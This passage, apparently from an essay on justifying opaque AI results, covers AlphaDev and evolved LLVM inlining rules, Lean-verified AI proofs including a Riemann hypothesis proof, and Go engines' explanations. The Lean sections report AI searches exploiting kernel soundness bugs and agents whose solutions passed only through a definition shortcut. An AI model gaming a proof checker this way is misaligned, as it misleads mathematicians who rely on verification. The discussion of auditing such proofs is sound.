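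The researchers translated the routines into C++ and submitted them for review before they entered LLVM's C++ library. The new code sorted five whole numbers up to 70 per cent faster. For lists of more than 250,000 numbers, the gain was at most about 2 or 3 per cent, and on one Intel processor, long lists of decimal numbers took about 1 per cent longer to sort.

The evidence for another AlphaDev routine was much weaker. The routine decodes numbers in a data format that Google uses, and ran about three times as fast as the human version. It reads up to five bytes, which can hold about a trillion different values, but the researchers tested it on 80 inputs that cover common uses. Those tests are reasonable evidence that the routine usually works, but they don't show that it is correct on every input, as a compiler requires.

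### From a readable cost to a network

LLVM's handwritten inlining rule covers only profitability. It compares the cost of inlining a call with a threshold, and that cost excludes instructions that later clean-up steps would remove. At 5 units per instruction, a function with 60 instructions costs 300, above the default threshold of 225. If one call passes a fixed value that makes 20 of those instructions unnecessary, the cost for that call falls to 200 and the compiler inlines it.

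Other parts of the rule are harder to justify individually. Functions without branches get a bonus, as do functions with many instructions that process several numbers at once. The compiler may also put off a decision if it seems better to inline the calling function into its own callers first. An engineer can trace these parts of the rule in the code, but their effect on the whole program is hard to predict because each inlining changes the functions that the compiler considers next.

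Trofin and colleagues instead used a neural network to make this decision when the aim is a small program. For each call, the network takes 11 numbers and outputs whether to inline the call. Three of the numbers describe the calling function, three describe the function it calls, including how many places use it, and three describe the call itself, such as how many of the values it passes are constants. The last two are the number of functions and the number of calls in the file.

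Ideally, the researchers would have rewarded each decision according to the bytes it saved:

reward = size of caller before − size of caller after + size of the inlined function, if the compiler deletes it

For "report", this gives 400 − 505 + 120 = 15 if the original is deleted and 400 − 505 = −105 if it is kept. But the compiler decides on inlining before it produces machine code, when these sizes are still unknown. The researchers therefore measured only the total size of each file, never whether a particular inlining was worthwhile. The network first learned to imitate LLVM's rule. The researchers then compiled the same files repeatedly with slightly varied decisions. If a file came out smaller than under LLVM's rule, the training made all the decisions in that file more likely, and if it came out larger, less likely.

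A Google search application with more than 28,000 files was 4.95 per cent smaller when compiled with the network than with LLVM's strongest size setting. A deeper network, trained by randomly varying its weights, reduced the size by 5.94 per cent but needed about 60 times as much computing. Because the weights are fixed, the same source code always produces the same program. Using the network adds about 1 per cent to compilation time.

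An engineer who wants to know why the compiler inlined "report" can read the 11 inputs and the answer, but not a cost and a threshold that explain it. The weights don't have meanings that one can look up separately, as the lines of the handwritten rule do. This is a problem even though the smaller network has fewer constants than the rule has lines. It has two inner layers with 40 and 20 units, which comes to about 1,300 weights and other constants if the inputs go into it directly. Trofin and colleagues store the weights in a binary file and note that comparing two versions line by line is of little use.

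They proposed other ways to deal with a bad decision. Engineers can add the program where it occurred to the training files and retrain. If that fails, they can look for information missing from the network's inputs, or ask a machine-learning specialist to change the training method. In an emergency, they can return to an older network or to the handwritten rule for the affected file. The researchers had little experience with these repairs at the time. They also put a hard limit on how much a file may grow, because a correct program that keeps expanding can become very slow to compile.

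### Rules that Magellan wrote

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of measurement to search for code instead of weights. Their system, Magellan, has to rebuild LLVM for each C++ rule that its language model writes. To save time, the model can leave the constants open so that a separate autotuner can try different values without new code or another rebuild.

The search for smaller programs started from a rule that never inlined anything. In one version, the language model had to combine 38 ready-made measurements of the code. After a day and a half, the best rule made the search application 4.27 per cent smaller than LLVM's handwritten rule did. In the other, the model could use any information that LLVM provides. Progress was slower at first, but the reduction reached 5.23 per cent in the same time. With the autotuner, Magellan passed 5 per cent in about five hours, and the share of invalid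 attempts fell from over 65 per cent to 13 per cent.

The gains carried over to code that Magellan had not used in the search. On four monthly versions of the same application, the evolved rule saved between 5.75 and 5.95 per cent, which was about the same as or slightly more than the neural network in use at Google. On more than ten other programs, it saved an average of 8.79 per cent, compared with 8.52 for the network. The difference is small and the network was about two years old, so this is better evidence that readable code can match a network than that it can outperform one.

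Speed was much harder to improve. Each trial meant compiling clang, LLVM's own C and C++ compiler, and timing it, and the timings were noisy. After 60 rounds, the best rule still made clang 2.4 per cent slower than the handwritten rule did. After 100 rounds, or about a week, a newer language model that also started from nothing had only matched the handwritten rule. Chen and colleagues eventually gained 0.61 per cent by giving the newer model the older one's best rule as a starting point. The search had therefore stalled before reaching the limit of what an inlining rule can achieve. They measured the improvement only on clang, the program on which the rule had evolved.

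Outside inlining, Magellan also found a rule for choosing among equivalent versions of a calculation in XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. The rule did 7 per cent better than handwritten ones. On a contest problem about dividing calculations among processors, Magellan's results were comparable to those of the top entrants.

*The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, distinguishes language models that choose among a compiler's valid options from those that rewrite a program themselves. The first kind can't produce an invalid change, but the second kind's output needs separate validation. Magellan's language model writes code, but that code only chooses among inlinings that LLVM has already found legal, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the compiler's output is always correct. But a new rule can lead the compiler to combine changes in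 ways the old rule rarely did, which could expose bugs in the compiler's existing code.

### Reading an evolved rule

The rule for small programs is short enough to summarise. It first obeys any instruction from the programmer always or never to inline a function. Otherwise, it proceeds as follows:

1. Inline the function if it has fewer than 10 instructions.
2. Inline it if it has a single use and at most 150 instructions.
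3. Inline it if it doesn't touch memory and its weighted size is below 150, or if it only reads memory and its weighted size is below 75.
4. Otherwise, start with a threshold of 25, add bonuses and subtract penalties, and inline the function if its weighted size is below the result.

The weighted size counts calls and branches as 3, memory access and most arithmetic with decimal numbers as 2, and most other instructions as 1.

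If "report" has 30 instructions, the compiler inlines it because of the second step. This explanation is faithful, and the step is sensible because when a function has only one caller, the copy can replace the original. But the code checks only whether the function has a single use in the file, not whether the compiler can delete the original. If other files might call "report", the rule would still inline it, and the program would grow by 105 bytes. The condition differs slightly from its rationale, as does the chess bonus that checks only for pawns on a rook's file. A single use more often means that the original can be deleted when the compiler processes the whole program at once.

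A reader can also find parts that do very little. The fourth step adds 80 to the threshold for functions with a single use, with the comment "Significantly increases threshold". But the second step has already handled every such function of up to 150 instructions. Any that remain have a weighted size of at least 151, and the bonus alone raises the threshold only from 25 to 105, so it matters only in combination with other bonuses.

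The constants in the rule for speed came from the autotuner, and they are harder to defend. The rule starts with a threshold of 200 and multiplies it by 10 if a call is "hot", which normally means it runs very often. With the tuned values, a call is hot if it runs more than one-eighth as often as the function that contains it. Suppose "load" reads 1,000 records each time it runs and one of them is damaged. The call to "report" then runs once per run of "load", so the rule treats it as hot. With a bonus of 12 for being in a loop, the threshold is (200 + 12) × 10 = 2,120, and the compiler would inline almost any error handler into the loop. This may or may not be a good idea, and the available evidence is only that clang ran 0.61 per cent faster with the whole rule.

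200 and 10 are each the highest value the autotuner was allowed to try, so higher ones might have been better. The rule also subtracts 22 from the threshold when a function calls itself. But the surrounding code rejects such calls before the rule runs, so this number has no effect, and no benchmark could have supported it.

Evolved code therefore offers more justification than a network, because a reviewer can object to a particular condition and change it, as with the readable models that Rudin recommends. But its constants are no better supported than a network's weights, since both rest on a set of benchmarks. LLVM's handwritten threshold of 225 has the same weakness, although its developers have tested it on many more programs over the years.

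Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that short code is maintainable, since a rule with broader aims might not stay short. The printed rule for size gives another reason for caution. For functions that programmers have marked to be kept small, it subtracts 20 from the threshold of 25, using a number type that cannot hold negative values. The check for results below zero comes after the subtraction, too late to catch them. If an engineer changed the 20 to 30 to make the rule more cautious, the result for a function with no arguments and several callers would be about 4.3 billion instead of zero. The compiler would then inline that function whatever its size, unless the first three steps had already decided the matter. The compiled program would still be correct, and no benchmark run with the original constants would have revealed the problem.

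## Machine-checked proofs and mathematical understanding

People who run a program seldom care why the compiler's changes were correct, as long as they were. Mathematicians usually want a proof to show why a theorem is true as well as that it is true. Proofs that people write tend to do both, at least for experts. Programs can now find and check proofs that show only that a theorem is true. The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

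### Two proofs of one theorem

The difference is visible in a small theorem that Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes from the ancient mathematician Diophantus. Both 5 and 13 are sums of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product, since 65 = 4² + 7². This works for any two such sums, because:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can confirm the formula by multiplying out both sides, but the calculation gives no hint of why such a formula should exist.

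Another proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. Replacing i with −i throughout a multiplication leaves it valid, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The product of two sums of two squares is therefore also a norm, and hence a sum of two squares.

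A reader who has grasped this proof can extend it to a new case. Using a square root of −2 in place of i turns the norm into a² + 2b², which suggests that the product of two numbers of that form also has that form. This is true. For example, 3 = 1² + 2×1² and 11 = 3² + 2×1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2×4². Avigad argues that a theory of mathematical understanding should be about abilities to think and reason, and extending a proof is a good example of such an ability.

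Avigad also quotes Henri Poincaré, who thought that most readers want to know whether each step of a proof is correct and also why the steps come in that order. This resembles Flint's demand for a simple and accurate story, except that the story here is about the proof rather than the program that found it.

### From hand-set weights to trained provers

The first theorem-proving programs imitated people. Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1956, worked backwards from a theorem to earlier results that would yield it, as a student might. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Two years later, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years (quoted in Dean and Naibo, *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, 2024), but it took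 38 years.

By then most provers no longer imitated human reasoning. Since the 1960s they had relied on resolution, a single rule that combines "a or b" with "not a or c" to get "b or c". A resolution prover assumes that the theorem is false and combines clauses until it reaches a contradiction. The number of clauses soon becomes enormous, so the prover needs a heuristic to choose which ones to combine next. Programmers usually gave each clause a weight based on its length and had the prover take the lightest first. A user who thought a symbol was distracting could give it a weight of 10 instead of 1, and the prover would put off every clause that contained it. These weights were easy to read, but as with LLVM's inlining threshold, it was hard to justify the values chosen.

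A prover of this family, specialised for equations, settled the Robbins problem in October 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" don't matter. The third is:

not (not (x or y) or not (x or not y)) = x

Boolean algebra satisfies the three Robbins axioms, but for 60 years mathematicians had failed to show that the rest of Boolean algebra follows from them. William McCune's program EQP found a derivation after about eight days of computing. It was short enough for people to check line by line, but the purpose of its steps was hard to see. In 1998 Bernd Dahn published a revised version that was easier to follow.

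Dean and Naibo classify this result as brute force because the program generated candidates and tested them. They add that the successes they examine all have a simple logical form, in which a computer can settle the question by checking a finite object. This description no longer fits everything AI has proved. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many numbers, so no list of examples could establish it. Their more general point still holds, because it rests on a theorem that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof.

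Trained provers came later, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024), which combined a neural network with a search for proofs in the formal language Lean. Nobody can read the network's criteria for choosing proof steps the way one could read a clause weight.

### The proof that nobody could survey

Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs before anyone trained a model to prove theorems. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour and considering one with the fewest countries. They compiled a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in such a map. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that shrinking it would give a smaller map whose four-colouring could be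 converted into a four-colouring of the original. The original map therefore doesn't need a fifth colour, which contradicts the assumption.

A reader can follow this outline but can't work through all the arrangements by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no person could survey the whole proof, and that accepting it meant changing what mathematicians mean by "proof". He argued that the computer's part was in effect an experiment, so the theorem rested partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly. Tymoczko imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, was so brilliant that they came to accept "Simon says" as a justification. People at least have reasons to think a computer is reliable, but those reasons concern the computer rather than maps.

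In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in Coq, covering both the argument and the computer's case analysis. Readers no longer had to trust programs written specially for the problem, only a general proof checker that many people had tested. This answered most of the worry about errors but did not make the proof surveyable. William Thurston, whom Avigad quotes, had attributed the controversy mainly to mathematicians' desire to understand a theorem they already believed, rather than to worry about errors. The same complaint applies to SAT proofs such as the 200-terabyte one about Pythagorean triples.

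### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or programs write mathematics as code. According to Lean's textbook, every step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, down to basic axioms. Authors rarely write these steps out. They give commands called tactics, such as "simplify this expression", and each tactic builds part of a detailed formal object called a proof term. The kernel, a comparatively small program, then checks the finished term against a fixed set of logical rules.

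The lecture *Introduction to Lean* uses 2 + 2 = 4 as an example. One tactic proves it with a very short term and leaves the kernel to do the arithmetic during checking, while other tactics produce long chains of small rewriting steps. As with a SAT solver's certificate, the check doesn't depend on how a tactic or a neural network found the term. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean treats it as an extra axiom, so it appears when anyone lists the axioms behind the theorem. An ordinary complete proof depends on at most three standard axioms.

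Users still have to trust the kernel itself, which can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker that other programmers had written independently. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel's handling of certain nested data types, and used the bug to prove "false". Every statement follows from "false", so the kernel could be made to accept any statement.

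Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A second checker, Nanoda, had not helped because it had a different, unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, according to Lean's release note (2026). Two checkers that make independent mistakes protect well against accidents, but much less well against a search that is rewarded for any proof they accept. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expected more of this, writing that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," as Openwall (2026) reported.

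### Four questions about a Lean proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives four questions that people should ask before they accept a theorem because of such code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
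2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof free of tricks that exploit a bug in the kernel?

Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard uses a two-line Lean version of the theorem to show how a statement can go wrong. The Lean version covers all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

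People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had tried to exclude zero by requiring abc < 0, when the correct condition is abc > 0. No natural numbers satisfy abc < 0, so the theorem would be true only because it covers no cases, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes real cases, including a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 solutions because of a shortcut in a definition, not because the agents had found a real proof.

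An expert can usually compare the two versions of a theorem easily, but some statements depend on long definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose contents experts check by hand. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement uses about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't make the classification false, as the zeros did for Fermat's theorem, but poor evidence that they don't make it too easy to prove.

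According to Xena, 290 of OpenAI's results come with Lean code, but in about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formal versions were still incomplete.

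Compiling a formal proof may need a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

For the last two questions, Buzzard recommends a tool called Comparator. Someone writes a short challenge file that contains only the statement and imports only trusted definitions. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. This prevents an author from redefining a symbol to make an easy theorem look like a hard one. A stricter mode also runs several independently written checkers. Lean's documentation lists what users still have to trust, including the isolated environment that keeps the submitted code from interfering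 with the check. In mid-November nobody had yet run these tests on many of OpenAI's results, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

### A correct Lean proof of a wrong argument

Even if all four answers are yes, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. When the researchers asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean code as a check of the written argument would have accepted a false factorisation.

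Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. One estimate in the paper bounds a result using four more derivatives of a function than the result involves, while the closest Lean theorems need five. The Lean code also has a different bound on the effect of pressure and reaches it by a different argument. Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof is complete without the paper's versions. The researchers say they aren't claiming the paper is wrong. They conclude that it needs the same review as any other paper, because the certificate covers the Lean proof and not the paper's text.

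They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers all possible texts, including ones of unlimited ambiguity, so people can still compare one paper with one piece of code. The chatbot itself found the discrepancy about derivatives in under four minutes, once the researchers told it which lemma worried them.

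*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) makes a compatible point about ten earlier results. An OpenAI model produced the arguments, people prepared the papers with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. Errors can enter at each stage, and a certificate for the Lean version doesn't cover the other two. This hardly matters to readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to those who want to learn why, because the paper is the only part they can read.

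### Seventeen million lines

The zeta function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6, …. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

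Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines in these files, which contain almost no comments. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. Alpöge admitted not having mastered large parts of the argument.

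The proof was nevertheless in a form others could check at once. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had most of the results the same day, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof using Buzzard's four questions.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It is the definition already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
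| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools confirmed an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The statement is the easiest part to inspect because it takes only one line in Lean. Under the statement, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes s = 1, where the function has no finite value. A reader can see that this is what Riemann conjectured without reading the other 17 million lines.

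Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checker Nanoda took 28 minutes to accept the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. In a third checker, five of the 175,187 files exceeded a limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks from the original archive, again without errors.

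Con-leche is especially valuable after the false Collatz disproof in July because its developers have proved that it cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. The checkers also worked on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the source files could not reach. On 22 November the full Comparator run was still unfinished, and Maier reports that Buzzard was waiting for it. Within days, a much shorter version of the proof removed that last reservation.

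### Attempts to map the argument

Readers began trying to work out what the 17 million lines were about. The illustrated atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. In outline, if a zero lay off the critical line, with real part 0.7 for example, certain sums over primes up to x would fluctuate by roughly x^0.7. For x = 10¹⁰ that is ten million, a hundred times x^0.5. The proof constructs combinations of such sums whose size in one direction stays below a power of x with exponent barely above 0.5, throughout arbitrarily distant ranges of x. Analysis then shows that no zero can lie to the right of the line. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so none can lie to the left either.

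According to the atlas, the hard part is proving the bound on the sums. Its compilers checked separately that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound, a step that uses fairly familiar mathematics. Proving the bound requires chains of about √x constructions called theta lifts, and tools from many other parts of number theory. An outsider can learn from the atlas what the main parts are for, but not why the bound holds.

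Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* charts how many fields of mathematics the proof draws on and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search against Kasparov. The comparison fits the proof's breadth and apparent lack of new theory, but it fits less well with Alpöge's note, which describes a deliberate attempt to adapt Stepanov's older method. That method proves a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis using functions that vanish many times over at a single point. Whole numbers offer no obvious equivalent, and according to Maier's summary of the note, Claude supplied the decisive idea of imitating it with the chain of theta lifts. Someone who knows this has at least part of the kind of reason Poincaré wanted.

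Volunteers also tried to shrink the code. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the proof, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Most of the rest builds general tools, including many established theories that Lean's library lacked. Deleting everything the final theorems didn't refer to would have saved at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

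Rewriting worked far better. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two new versions that prove the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code and builds in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original proof needed 21 hours on a powerful one. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition passed Comparator's strictest mode the next day, with all six checkers accepting it. Sernau's team wrote the other edition for human readers, with about 300,000 lines of code and plenty of documentation.

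The two editions test a proposal in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) that a proof becomes more comprehensible as it gets shorter relative to a shared library of known concepts. The paper also suggests that AI proofs may be hard to read partly because they repeat patterns without naming them. Cutting 17 million lines to 76,000 shows that most of the original was dispensable. But the edition for readers has about four times as much code as the compact one, even before counting comments. Shortening a proof evidently removes clutter up to a point, after which it may remove what a reader needs.

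The most ambitious prose account is Rubinstein's own working draft, written with the help of three AI systems. The version of 22 November has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical language. The draft doesn't fully prove any of the 13 and relies on the Lean code for what it leaves out. Mathematicians can use it to see how the argument is structured, but they can't yet read it as a proof.

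### Whether an unreadable text is a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that code like Alpöge's is enough. They argue that proof is special because it gives readers a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can go through the proof themselves. Proofs could do this, they say, because people could understand and share them. A formal proof can be valid even if people can do neither, so they propose to define proof by its ability to give people insight. They admit that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often rely on colleagues' results outside their own field.

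A defender of the certificate can reply that Lean also spares readers from taking anyone's word, since anyone with a large enough computer can download Alpöge's proof and run con-leche in a few minutes. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman is unconvinced. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptical colleague who objects to every weak step. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, a modern form of Tymoczko's worry about Simon. Lean does have an unusually good record, however, and con-leche comes with a proof of its own reliability.

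Writing a proof so that people can understand it protects less well against error than checking it by machine. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that several people using AI models had reported problems in the draft within about eight hours. Masullo's draft was written for people to understand and discuss, as De Toffoli and Duede ask. Although Alpöge's proof was not, it was still a far better basis for judging whether the hypothesis is true.

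Terence Tao accepts that AI can generate and verify proofs, but he argued in a July 2026 talk that somebody must also explain a proof well enough for the community to understand it (summarised in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*). Otherwise other mathematicians are unlikely to take it up, and it will not reach the textbooks that engineers and physicists learn from, and that AI systems have learned from too. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three new results in order of how "digested" they were, starting with a readable paper on fluid flow and ending with the Riemann proof.

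Much of this disagreement is about the word "proof", since none of these writers' positions depends on the Riemann hypothesis being in doubt. The practical difference is clearer in terms of abilities, which Avigad emphasizes. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the certificate alone is enough to remove that assumption. But Alpöge's theorems cover only the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, while mathematicians expect the same pattern in much broader families. Extending the proof to those families requires knowing which steps depend on special features of the functions it already covers, and the checkers' verdict doesn't include that information.

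## Relying on win rates in Go

The programs that checked the Riemann proof could at least settle whether the theorem is true, but no certificate can show that a move on a half-empty Go board was the best one. The strongest Go programs choose moves with neural networks that nobody can read. People trust these programs because they win, which raises the question of how much a record of wins can justify.

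In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour are captured together when the opponent fills every empty point next to them (their liberties). A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives a few extra points, called komi, for moving second.

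### The reasons that GNU Go printed

GNU Go, an open-source program dating from 1989, chose its moves by collecting reasons for them. Its manual lists reasons such as attacking or defending a group, connecting two groups or cutting them apart, expanding territory, and affecting the number of eyes. The program then valued each move in points of territory, the same unit human players count. With one command, a user could see the candidate moves in any saved game, the reasons for each and the points they earned.

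One of the developers, bump (2002), posted the following list in *Strategic effect* for a move at S14 (column S, row 14) in a test position.

| Reason for playing S14 | Points |
|---|---|
| Change in territory | 6.41 |
| Strategic effect on the group at Q13 | 11.70 |
| Strategic effect on the group at R14 | 0.83 |
| Good shape | 7.71 |
| Connects stones | 0.20 |
| Total, with rounding | 26.84 |

GNU Go ranked S14 first, ahead of L9 (23.51), O13 (21.56) and M10 (20.45). Bump called S14 a bad choice because either player could wait to play there, while a heavy group in the centre needed defending at once. The list helps to locate the mistake, because it shows that only the points for shape put S14 ahead of O13, a move Bump preferred. Without those points, S14 would have 19.13 and O13 would have 19.56.

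GNU Go accounts for shape by multiplying a move's points for territory and strategy by 1.05ˢ, where s is a score from stored patterns. The move at S14 had an s of 7, so good shape increased those points by 40.7 per cent (1.05⁷ ≈ 1.407). If several patterns match, the largest score counts in full and each other pattern adds only 1, so patterns worth 5 and 3 give an s of 6. According to the manual, the program would otherwise overvalue moves that match several patterns. The manual doesn't include a reason for choosing 1.05.

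Because the points had a meaning outside the program, players could dispute them. In another position, GNU Go valued a move at 48 points. Bump agreed that the move was extremely large, but not that large, and saw that the program had added up its effects on three separate groups. Other entries were obscure even to the program's developers. Morris (2001) called one of them, strategic effect, a "mysterious value" and asked for more detailed output, partly to discourage colleagues from removing something they didn't understand.

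Developers still had to test the weights by their results, as Stockfish's developers did. Bump's list came from an experiment that doubled one of the strategic weights. The change broke more of the test positions listed in the message than it fixed.

GNU Go could give reasons for its moves but played poorly. It searched ahead in local fights but not across the whole board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports a tournament between programs in which GNU Go had an Elo rating of 431. Pachi, an open-source program based on Monte Carlo tree search, had 1,298, and AlphaGo on a single machine had 2,890. GNU Go's rank on an online Go server was 5 kyu, the level of a middling amateur.

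### From reasons to estimates

To support a move, the Monte Carlo programs that appeared from 2006 reported how often the search had tried it and what share of those tries had ended in a win. Neither number shows how much defending a group or connecting stones contributed to the move's value.

AlphaGo added more numbers, which Silver and colleagues display for a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion. For each candidate move, they give one network's estimate of the chance of winning, the average estimate from the positions the search reached, and the average result of fast simulated games. They also give a second network's probability that a human expert would play the move, the move's share of the search, and the principal variation. Fan Hui's next move departed from that variation, but he said after the game that the move AlphaGo had predicted was better.

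To score a position at the edge of its search, AlphaGo combined two estimates:

value = (1 − λ) × network's estimate + λ × result of one fast simulated game

With λ = 0.5, if the network estimates a 60 per cent chance of winning from a position but the simulated game ends in a loss, the position counts as 30 per cent. The search then averages many such values. Silver and colleagues chose 0.5 because AlphaGo played best with it. AlphaGo's rating fell to 2,177 with the network's estimates alone and to 2,416 with simulated games alone. The researchers suggest that the two methods complement each other, but the evidence for choosing 0.5 is the ratings.

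KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, also gives estimates in more familiar terms than win probability. It predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board. In the Life In 19x19 forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, proposed that a lead of 10 points should mean being 10 points better off than in a fair game. Under that definition, passing on the first move should lose 13 to 15 points, because komi would have to change by that much to make the game fair again. Users can check the program's estimate against that figure.

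Players can also use score estimates to grade individual moves. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) define the effect of a move as the difference it makes to the estimated score. If Black leads by 3 points before playing and by 1 afterwards, the move has an effect of −2. They used these figures to look for cheating in games between people. The figure shows how many points a move lost according to KataGo, but a player who wants to know why has to try other moves and compare the predictions.

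A map of predicted territory comes closest to GNU Go's reasons, since a player can look at it and object that a particular group is dead. But it may not be a faithful explanation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that KataGo learns to predict ownership because this speeds up training, and that it doesn't use the prediction to choose moves. The map and the win probability come from the same network, so they will often agree, but not necessarily in a given position.

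### Move 37

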